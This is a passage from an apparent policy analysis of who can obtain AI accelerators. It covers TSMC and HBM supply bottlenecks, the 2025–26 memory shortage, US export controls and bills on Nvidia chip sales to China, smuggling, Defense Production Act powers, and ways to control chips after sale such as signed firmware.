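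Huang's rules suit large buyers better, even if Nvidia follows them exactly. A hyperscaler can forecast its needs years ahead and have a building with power waiting. A cooperative may not be able to raise money for a building until it has a delivery date, and by then it could lose its turn. A queue at a fixed price is still better for small buyers than an auction, provided they pay the same price as everyone else.

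Buyers often pay different prices for the same chip. The Institute for Progress found H200s, an Nvidia accelerator released in 2024, on sale online for $30,000 to $34,000, while industry sources put the price for some customers at $17,000 to $19,000. At those prices, the online buyer pays 1.6 to 2 times as much per chip. Bulk discounts are common in most industries, but here they mean that a group of small owners would need considerably more money than one large owner to assemble the same fleet.

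AI chips were also hard to rent in early 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small cluster and none had one available. The median rent for an H200 had risen from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though Nvidia had released a better chip in the meantime and rents for older chips usually fall.

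### The moving bottleneck

The component that limits the number of accelerators has changed repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates how much of each component the American designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed. SemiAnalysis has made forecasts for TSMC's 3-nanometre (3nm) process, which most new accelerators now use. The table shows both sets of estimates.

| Component | Period | Users counted | Share of output |
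|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Four US designers | Nearly all |
| CoWoS packaging | Late 2025 | Four US designers | 80–85% |
| HBM | Second half of 2025 | Four US designers | Nearly all |
| Leading-edge logic | 2024 and 2025 | Four US designers | About 11% |
| 3nm logic only | 2026 (forecast) | All AI-related chips | Just under 60% |
| 3nm logic only | 2027 (forecast) | All AI-related chips | 86% |

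When packaging constraints eased in 2025, designers could finish more chips and needed more HBM for them. New chips such as Nvidia's B300 also began to use more memory each. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. American export controls had closed most of the Chinese market for HBM, which left more for the four designers, but they soon took up that supply too.

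Leading-edge logic was easier to get because phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of it. AI designers used only 11% of the total, so they could get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for TSMC to build a fab. This works well until the AI share becomes large. Suppose that leading-edge capacity starts at 100 units and grows by 20% a year, while AI use starts at 11 units and doubles each year. Other users begin with 89 units and have 98 after one year and 100 after two. In the third year, AI use reaches 88 of 173 units, which leaves other users with 85, or 15% less than the year before.

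The shortages began at different times but could overlap. SemiAnalysis described packaging as tight but easing in March 2026, and Huang said in April that people had stopped talking about it. But in September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was again in short supply, along with TSMC's two most advanced processes.

### Phone chips and AI chips on the same wafers

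TSMC's 3nm lines first made chips for phones and PCs. Apple used them for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel followed. In 2026 all the main accelerator families moved to 3nm, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Chiam and colleagues estimate that accelerators, together with the processors and network chips used with them, take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Part of the change is due to some phone makers' existing plans to move to the newer 2nm process.

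TSMC's accounts are consistent with this shift. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary server and PC processors, rose from 61% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. Total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period, and high-performance computing accounted for about nine-tenths of that growth. Phones fell from 26% of revenue to 21%, though phone revenue rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion.

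SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" that gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, because AI chips are larger, sell for more and come with multi-year commitments. But in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company does not "play favorites among our customers" while capacity is tight. Both accounts can be true if TSMC applies the same commercial tests to everyone and AI designers do better on them. Chen's supply-chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip unit received more 3nm capacity as it brought more designs to production. Apple's position suggests that a large, reliable buyer can keep its access to advanced capacity even if it mainly sells phones.

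TSMC's 3nm lines were expected to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and the company had no spare cleanroom space for more machines. An AI designer that wanted more wafers therefore needed another customer to give some up. SemiAnalysis expected phones to use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. It estimated that reallocating a quarter of them, about 109,000 wafers, would be enough for roughly 0.7 million extra Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's v7 TPUs.

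That comes to 6.4 Rubins per wafer, about a third of the 19 B200s per wafer that Epoch AI's figures imply. The difference may be partly because a Rubin system also needs 3nm wafers for its central processor, network switches and optical links. Phone processors are far smaller, and a wafer could plausibly yield 500 working ones if each is about 100 square millimetres. At that rate, the same 109,000 wafers would have supplied about 55 million phones, and each extra Rubin would replace nearly 80 phone processors.

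The 0.7 million Rubins would also need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, based on the 288 gigabytes per chip that SemiAnalysis's figures imply. That is roughly 5% of the HBM that the firm expected buyers to want in 2026. With every HBM maker sold out, the memory would have to be diverted from other buyers' accelerators or from production lines that make ordinary DRAM.

### TSMC's caution

The wafer shortage stems from decisions TSMC made several years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay in a technology business newsletter, points out that TSMC's capital spending was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a surge in hyperscaler spending. TSMC raised its spending by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and announced $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026. New fabs take so long to build that TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, expected the 2026 spending to add almost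 no supply that year and only a little in 2027.

Wei said he was "very nervous" about the sum and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC. Stratechery describes his caution as rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are in its buildings and machines, so an idle fab costs almost as much as a busy one, and TSMC would bear that cost if it overbuilt. If it builds too little, most of the loss falls on its customers, because the cloud companies miss revenue they could have earned with more chips.

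Epoch AI estimates that TSMC receives about $1,970 for the dies and packaging in each B200, and that Nvidia makes about $25,600 on the chip. At TSMC's company-wide gross margin of about 66%, its gross profit is about $1,300. The cloud company that buys the chip expects to profit from it too. If TSMC fails to build capacity for one B200, it gives up about a twentieth as much profit as Nvidia does.

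Stratechery concludes that begging TSMC to build more will not work and that only the fear of losing customers to Samsung or Intel would persuade it. But TSMC raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July, without having lost much business to either. It has also added 3nm capacity, although it normally stops expanding a process once capacity reaches its target. So strong demand and pressure from customers have had some effect. Huang argues that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see enough demand. However, according to 박, TSMC said in October that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for customers' difficulties with power and finance.

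This cap on total supply affects hyperscalers as well as small buyers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have all said they could use more capacity than they have, so TSMC's caution seems unlikely to be a plan to help them. But the total is fixed for two or three years, so any buyer who gets more chips leaves fewer for the rest.

### When one chip takes the place of another

A small owner might hope to avoid this competition by buying older chips that the hyperscalers no longer want. After the United States decided to allow some sales of H200s to China, on condition that they did not reduce supply to American customers, the Institute for Progress studied whether making an older chip for one buyer takes a newer chip away from another.

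How much making one chip displaces another depends on what the two have in common. In some cases both use the same finished part, which the study calls unit rivalry. The H200 and the B200, for example, use the same type of HBM stack, which contains eight memory dies. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so each H200 uses enough memory for 0.75 of a B200. If the supply of stacks cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s could displace about 75,000 B200s.

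Using scarce capacity to make an H200 instead of B200s yields more chips but less total computing power. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. The buyer of one H200 gains 1,979 trillion operations a second, while the buyers of B200s lose 0.75 of a chip, or 3,375 trillion, which is about 1.7 times as much.

In other cases the parts differ but are made on the same equipment, which the study calls capacity rivalry. The H200 and Nvidia's Rubin use different generations of HBM, so a stack made for one will not fit the other. But SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both generations on the same process, and TSMC's processes for the two chips share 85% to 90% of their machines. An order for H200s can therefore delay Rubins, but only after the manufacturers change their production plans. Nvidia can move identical stacks between its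 own products much faster, without any supplier changing what it makes.

Nvidia used this freedom in early 2026. After about 250,000 new H200s had been made for Chinese customers, it halted production in March while it waited for Beijing's approval, and reportedly moved the capacity to Rubin chips for American customers. Weeks later it resumed H200 production. If Nvidia makes H200s for China with capacity it has already booked, its other customers wait longer. If it obtains extra capacity, buyers of Google's, Amazon's or AMD's chips may lose out instead.

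The 75,000 figure is an upper bound because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks. The think tank also wrote the study to help officials enforce limits on exports to China, and a high estimate of displacement supports stricter limits. Still, the same calculation applies to any buyer of new H200s. A cooperative that ordered 100,000 of them would use 600,000 memory stacks, just as a Chinese company would, and Nvidia could instead use those stacks in more expensive B200s for another buyer.

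Unsold stock is an exception to this scarcity. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s in late 2025, after worldwide sales of new H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The study found only weak evidence that selling those chips at the prices then on offer would reduce the supply to American customers. Small owners may therefore have a better chance of getting chips from a discontinued line than by placing a new order.

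### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Almost every household buys DRAM in its phones and computers, though few try to buy data-centre accelerators. Much of that DRAM comes from the same three companies that supply HBM to Nvidia and Google. The memory shortage is therefore the best natural experiment so far on what happens to small, scattered owners when AI companies want the same factories' output.

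HBM takes up a much larger share of DRAM wafers than of DRAM bits. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times in the newest generation. By their figures, HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that buyers want in 2026, which at these ratios uses between 22% and 28% of the wafers. The 288 gigabytes in a single Rubin use wafer capacity that could have made about 1,100 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for some 140 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

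The multiplier also limits how many more accelerators AI companies can get when consumers buy less. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But chipmakers would get only a third to a quarter as many gigabits if they used the same wafers for HBM, enough to meet 20% to 27% of that demand.

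Device buyers have lost a lot. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%, with a further fall in 2027, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). At those rates, buyers would spend about 11% more in total for 14% fewer phones. The drop in shipments is close to the bad end of SemiAnalysis's main forecast, which was a fall of 10% to 15% for consumer devices. IDC also says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity.

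The poorest buyers lose most, because memory is a larger part of a cheap phone's cost. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 a gigabit, the 4 gigabytes in a $150 phone cost about $61, or 40% of its price, while the 12 gigabytes in a $1,200 phone cost about $182, or 15%. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of the rise in the average phone price reflects the disappearance of the cheapest models.

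Gaming GPUs bear more directly on who owns AI compute, because they are the most powerful AI chips that many individuals can buy. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia has reportedly cancelled its plans to release new ones in 2026, the first such gap in nearly 30 years, and was expected to cut production of certain gaming models by as much as 30% to 40% and use the memory for AI chips. Gamers had no chance to outbid data centres for that memory, because Nvidia had already bought it and chose to put it in a more profitable product.

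Some buyers outside AI have protected themselves. Samsung says that phone, car and network-equipment companies now want long-term agreements too. A large phone maker can sign a five-year contract and pass the higher cost on to its customers, who have no similar way to protect themselves. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80% (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

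The comparison with AI chip owners is imperfect in two ways. First, a person who can't afford a new phone can usually keep the old one for another year with little inconvenience, but an owner of AI chips who doesn't buy newer ones quickly falls behind. Second, nobody had a motive to keep phones from the public, so the shortage shows what happens to small buyers when suppliers are indifferent to them. A supplier or government that wanted to keep chips from small owners could presumably restrict their access further.

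### Whether this is ordinary pricing

Most of these events have an innocent explanation. Demand rose faster than factories could expand, prices went up, and output went to the buyers who would pay the most or commit for the longest. The memory makers' choices support this reading. They moved wafers to HBM when it earned better margins than ordinary DRAM. When rising prices made ordinary DRAM's margins as good as HBM's or better, SK Hynix shifted some capacity back, which a company trying to deprive consumers of memory would not have done.

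Price alone doesn't determine who gets capacity, however. Some customers reportedly offered TSMC double the usual price for wafers, which they would not have needed to do if the usual price had balanced supply and demand. Nvidia says it sticks to its quoted prices when demand surges. A seller that charges less than the market would bear has to choose among willing buyers in some other way. TSMC looks at orders, product plans, finances and power supplies, while Nvidia looks at forecasts, purchase orders and whether the data centre is ready. A hyperscaler will meet these criteria more easily than a cooperative, even though none of them is explicitly about size.

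*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly, and that supply-chain sources found this more significant than its record October earnings. A supplier can use bargaining power to get better terms or to exclude a buyer, and so far the public evidence concerns terms. The clearest sign of deliberate exclusion would be a small buyer that matched a large one's price, deposit and readiness and still received no capacity. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the Institute for Progress describes such a case. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the contracts and queues are private and few small buyers could match those conditions.

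The motive behind an allocation may make no difference to how compute is distributed. Suppose again that small owners hold 10 of the world's 100 units of compute and that the total doubles every year. This time they are free to buy, but high prices and early bookings leave them only 2% of the new chips. After one year they hold 12 of 200 units, or 6%. After four years they hold 40 of 1,600, or 2.5%. Their holdings have quadrupled but their share has fallen by three-quarters, although nobody refused to sell to them. A deliberate policy of selling them 2% of new chips would have had the same result.

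The motive matters more for how long the squeeze lasts. High prices encourage suppliers to build more capacity, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the memory boom will end in overcapacity. Small buyers could then find cheap memory while the holders of five-year contracts still had to take deliveries. SK Hynix, however, expects the shortage to last through 2030. If the total in the example above doubled once more by then, small owners would need 280 of the next 1,600 units, or 17.5%, to get back to a 10% share.

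## Cutting buyers off from new chips

High prices and early bookings can make chips hard for small buyers to get, even if nobody refuses to sell to them. A government can go further and forbid the sale. The United States has restricted chip sales to Chinese buyers for years, changing course several times, and its restrictions have produced more evidence than any other attempt to deny chips to would-be owners.

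### How Washington controls a factory in Taiwan

Governments usually block sales abroad through export licences. Exporters need permission to ship listed goods to certain countries or companies. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the lists and decides on applications. It reviews some case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them.

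TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods exported from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced fab uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a licence from Washington. If TSMC shipped the chip without one, the company would risk losing access to the machines, spare parts and software that keep its fabs running.

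### From one company to a whole country

The US government began requiring licences for American companies' sales to Huawei in May 2019. In May 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC as well, by requiring foundries to get a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed. Foundries had 120 days to finish orders already in production. In August the government extended the rule to chips designed by other firms, so that Huawei could not buy those instead. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in mid-September.

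Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021, although part of the drop came from the sale of its Honor brand. Huawei did not launch a phone with a new advanced processor until August 2023, and that processor was made in China. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet TSMC's revenue grew by about 31% in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity. When chips are scarce, a foundry can obey an order to drop a customer without losing much revenue.

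The controls of October 2022 applied to China as a whole and covered AI accelerators. They caught chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and stayed within the limits. A year later the government dropped the test for link speed and based the limits on a measure called total processing performance:

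total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

A second test divides this score by the area of the chip's dies, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small, dense chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under both limits. It scores 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | Total processing performance | US licensing policy for sales to China |
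|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

A ban on finished accelerators leaves the buyer free to make its own, so the US government also restricted what a Chinese manufacturer would need. The 2022 rules covered American chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs. Japan and the Netherlands added controls in 2023, and the Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping any EUV machine to China. In December 2024, Washington restricted all types of HBM then in production, using the foreign direct product rule to cover SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM beforehand, and they could still import it inside permitted accelerators such as the H20.

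### Two permissions for one chip

The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In the meantime, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

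To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for use there. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who would use them remotely.

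Under the cap, China can get at most a third of the chips that go to the United States and China combined. Based on past sales, the Institute for Progress estimates that the rule could permit between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. Because the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, a million of them would also have nearly doubled the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their share. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s.

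The condition on American supply could be much stricter than the cap. The Institute for Progress reads it to mean that an export fails if even one American customer would have bought the chips at the price offered to China, reportedly about $27,000 each. New production would almost certainly fail too, because making H200s displaces American orders for better chips. But the Bureau published no method for checking this, and the government had a financial reason to be lenient because Nvidia had agreed to give it 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. At $27,000 a chip, that is $6,750 each, or up to $6.75 billion on a million chips.

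The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives a different reason for the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, argues in it that exports under controlled conditions will strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Supporters expect Chinese developers to stay dependent on Nvidia's chips and software if they can buy them, and to build up Chinese suppliers if they cannot. Opponents reply that Beijing will build up those suppliers either way.

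In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which issued import licences case by case. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

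In November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approvals, and Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling licensed chips from the same family to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, also cites a report by The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other departments' objections. If so, American officials were speeding up exports of chips that the Chinese government was not letting in.

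### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write tighter limits into law, so that a president cannot relax them alone. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American companies before exporting any to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December after reported resistance from the White House, according to an article from The Hill reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). The supply conditions of the January 2026 rule keep the act's central idea.

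Three other bills have since advanced further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported. American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bills, reports later votes of 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, and 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

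The AI OVERWATCH Act would originally have banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least two years and let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026)). In July, senators added all three bills to their version of the defence bill and shortened the ban to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), an article on the office website of Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor.

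Such a law could cut off supply abruptly. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered to the House in June, would cancel every existing licence for covered chips on the day of enactment. Officials would have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the government had sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. After that, they would have to give Congress at least 30 days to consider each licence, and they would have to certify that the sale would not reduce Americans' access to the chips or to components such as HBM.

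Mast's bill would also control any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 has about 4,000, so Nvidia could not avoid the controls again by lowering only the processing speed. But Congress could block an individual sale only by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines, including those made by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the servicing provision from a complete ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to maintain restricted machines in China. Fab equipment needs regular maintenance and new parts, so refusing permission could reduce the output of China's existing fabs.

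On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to put them in the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet voted on. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act the year before. Nvidia prevailed that time, but it could still lose despite its money.

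### What the denial achieved

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Export controls are probably a large part of the reason, since these companies had money and ordered far more chips than they received. But American hyperscalers also increased their spending enormously over the same years, and would have pulled ahead of most buyers even without the controls. Beijing's own import limits also kept chips out in 2026.

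The controls raised prices for those who still bought American chips. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with banned Nvidia B200s were selling in China for about 50% more than in the United States. At that premium, a buyer with a fixed budget gets a third fewer chips, and usually no warranty or support from Nvidia.

Chinese models suffered less than these figures might suggest. The best of them trail the leading American models by months, and Epoch AI has put the average gap since 2023 at about seven. A simple calculation shows what to expect from a shortage of compute alone. Suppose that the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that a rival has 1/k as much and grows at the same rate. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after

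t = ln k / ln g years.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. All Chinese companies together owned about a fifth as much compute as Google, so at that growth rate they would lag Google by one year. A seven-month lag would mean the leader has about 2.6 times as much compute.

This comparison is rough, because no developer puts all of its country's or its parent company's chips into one model. Still, Chinese developers seem to have done better than one would expect from their chips alone. They could learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and some used their chips very efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had made to comply with the first set of limits.

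The formula also shows why cutting off chips limits the quality of a rival's models less than the number of people they can serve. At the same growth rate, cutting a rival's compute by 90% delays it by about 17 months. But the rival can run only a tenth as many copies of any given model for as long as its compute stays 90% lower. A group that wanted AI for its own research or defence might find it easier to accept a somewhat older model than a tenth as many copies.

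### Smuggling and overseas rental

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lawmakers have long worried that restricted chips reach China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

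Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China, but in 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central figure is right, the number of chips smuggled that year was about a seventh of the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That would be enough to equip several serious AI developers, but far too few for Chinese companies to catch up with the American hyperscalers.

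Foundries have also made chips that ended up with buyers who had been cut off. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order had matched the die. A foundry knows a chip's design and who ordered it, but it may not be able to tell from these who will use the chip.

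Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in data centres abroad. Much of this rental has been legal because the chips never enter China, and American export law has mostly covered shipping chips, not using them remotely. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict it, according to Faisal. Like other renters, these companies depend on the data centre's operator, and Washington can pressure the operator by threatening to block its next shipment of chips.

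### Rationing compute by country

The Biden administration tried to control where nearly all the world's AI chips went. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. Export licenses for China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would still be denied by default. Most other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, could each buy a limited number of chips.

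Each country in the middle group had a basic allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027. An H100 counts as 15,832 units, so the allocation equaled about 49,900 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Companies there could receive more if the US government approved them individually or made an agreement with their country.

Small orders did not count against the ration. A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. At $30,000 a chip, that is $51 million of hardware, far more than a household or most universities would buy. So the rule would have restricted governments and the largest companies in these countries, but not small owners.

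An American hyperscaler could get a general authorisation to build data centres in the middle group of countries without drawing on each country's ration, as long as it kept at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country of that group. The easiest way for a country to get more than its ration was therefore to host machines owned by an American company. Supporters saw this as a way to keep chips out of Chinese hands, but it would also have concentrated ownership among companies that were already dominant.

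The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Mast's text contains a similar privilege, which would let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to most countries without a licence if it kept ownership of them, held most of its computing power in the United States and passed yearly checks. A hyperscaler already has the staff and records for this, but a cooperative would have to pay for them from a much smaller budget.

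### Denying chips to owners at home

Export law concerns foreign buyers, but a government could use the same chokepoints to cut domestic owners off from new chips. In some ways this would be easier for the US government, because the designers that decide which buyers get the chips, such as Nvidia and AMD, are subject to American law as American companies. It would not need a foreign direct product rule to reach them.

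The closest existing power is in the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and has renewed many times. Its first title lets the president give priority to orders that serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A supplier generally has to accept such an order, schedule it ahead of ordinary ones where necessary and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The Act also protects the supplier from liability to customers whose orders it delays as a result.

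A priority order can hurt other buyers even if nobody intends it to. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a medicine for thyroid eye disease, because government orders for Covid-19 vaccines had taken over its slots at a contract manufacturer. Chip buyers could lose their places in the same way, and those without long-term contracts would again lose the most. If 70% of a designer's output is under contract and priority orders take another 20%, the supply left for buyers without contracts falls by two-thirds, from 30% of output to 10%.

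The president can also allocate materials, or control how they are distributed, which is a stronger power than moving an order up the queue. Under Commerce Department regulations, officials can make a company reserve capacity, order it to do or stop doing something, or set the maximum quantity of a resource that may go to a particular use. Officials could use such a maximum to limit how many accelerators went to anyone outside an approved group of data centres.

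The Act lets the president use this power over civilian markets only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. A president might not find those conditions hard to meet for AI chips, which are scarce and which officials of both parties already describe as vital to national security. The Act also forbids people to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs, and an official hostile to private compute could try to apply that rule to a cooperative's stock of GPUs. The federal government has not used these powers to keep chips from small American owners.

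The Chinese government has kept chips from its own companies. ByteDance and Tencent are among the richest buyers in the world, and in 2026 they had a willing seller and American permission, yet Beijing could still hold their chips at the border. It apparently wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers, and the companies could buy Huawei's accelerators instead. A government that wanted to weaken private owners might not leave them an alternative. The United States also imports most of its accelerators, or the dies inside them, so they have to pass through customs there too.

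Small American owners would be weaker than China in several ways. China has its own chip industry and can retaliate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the return of H20 sales in July 2025 to a deal over China's rare-earth magnets, and a cooperative controls nothing that Washington needs as badly. Huawei spent billions of dollars stockpiling chips during its 120 days of notice. Chinese buyers also operate largely beyond the reach of American police and courts, whereas an owner in Ohio who bought smuggled accelerators would risk prison and have to run them on a local electricity supply.

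Buying in small quantities might protect individual owners a little. Export controls work best against named companies and large shipments, and officials would struggle to investigate a hundred thousand households that each bought one graphics card. Mast's text exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and a domestic ban might do the same to avoid angering gamers. American owners can also vote and challenge an order in court, although a two-year lawsuit would delay their purchases by two years even if they won.

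## Controlling chips after they are sold

Export bans and high prices affect only new chips. Owners who can no longer buy chips can keep running the ones they have, and a government that wanted to stop them would have to seize the chips or cut off their electricity. Doing that to a hundred thousand owners in many countries would take an enormous police operation. If the chips had a built-in control, one office could limit all of them.

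After the sale, owners also still depend on the manufacturer for software, repairs and sometimes licences. The table lists six ways a manufacturer or government could limit or track a chip that someone else owns.

| Lever | What the controller needs | What the owner notices | How quickly it works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and drivers | The signing key, and owners who install the new version | Lower speed or a missing function | At the next update | Exists |
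| Software licences | A program that slows or stops without a licence | Warnings, then slower work | Minutes to days | Exists for some software |
| Withheld updates | Control of the driver and programming tools | New software does not run and security holes stay open | Months to years | Exists, mostly for old chips |
| Spare parts and repair | Control of parts and warranties | Broken chips stay broken | Years | Exists |
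| Location verification | A secret key in each chip and servers within range | Usually nothing | Quick to raise an alarm, but does not slow the chip | Exists on a small scale |
| Periodic operating licence | A secure check in the chip and the key that signs licences | The chip slows or stops | When the last licence runs out | Proposed |

### Firmware, drivers and software licences

An accelerator comes with firmware, low-level software that starts the chip and manages its memory, power and clock speed. The owner's computer also needs a driver, a program that passes work to the chip. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a secret private key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It loads only firmware with a valid signature.

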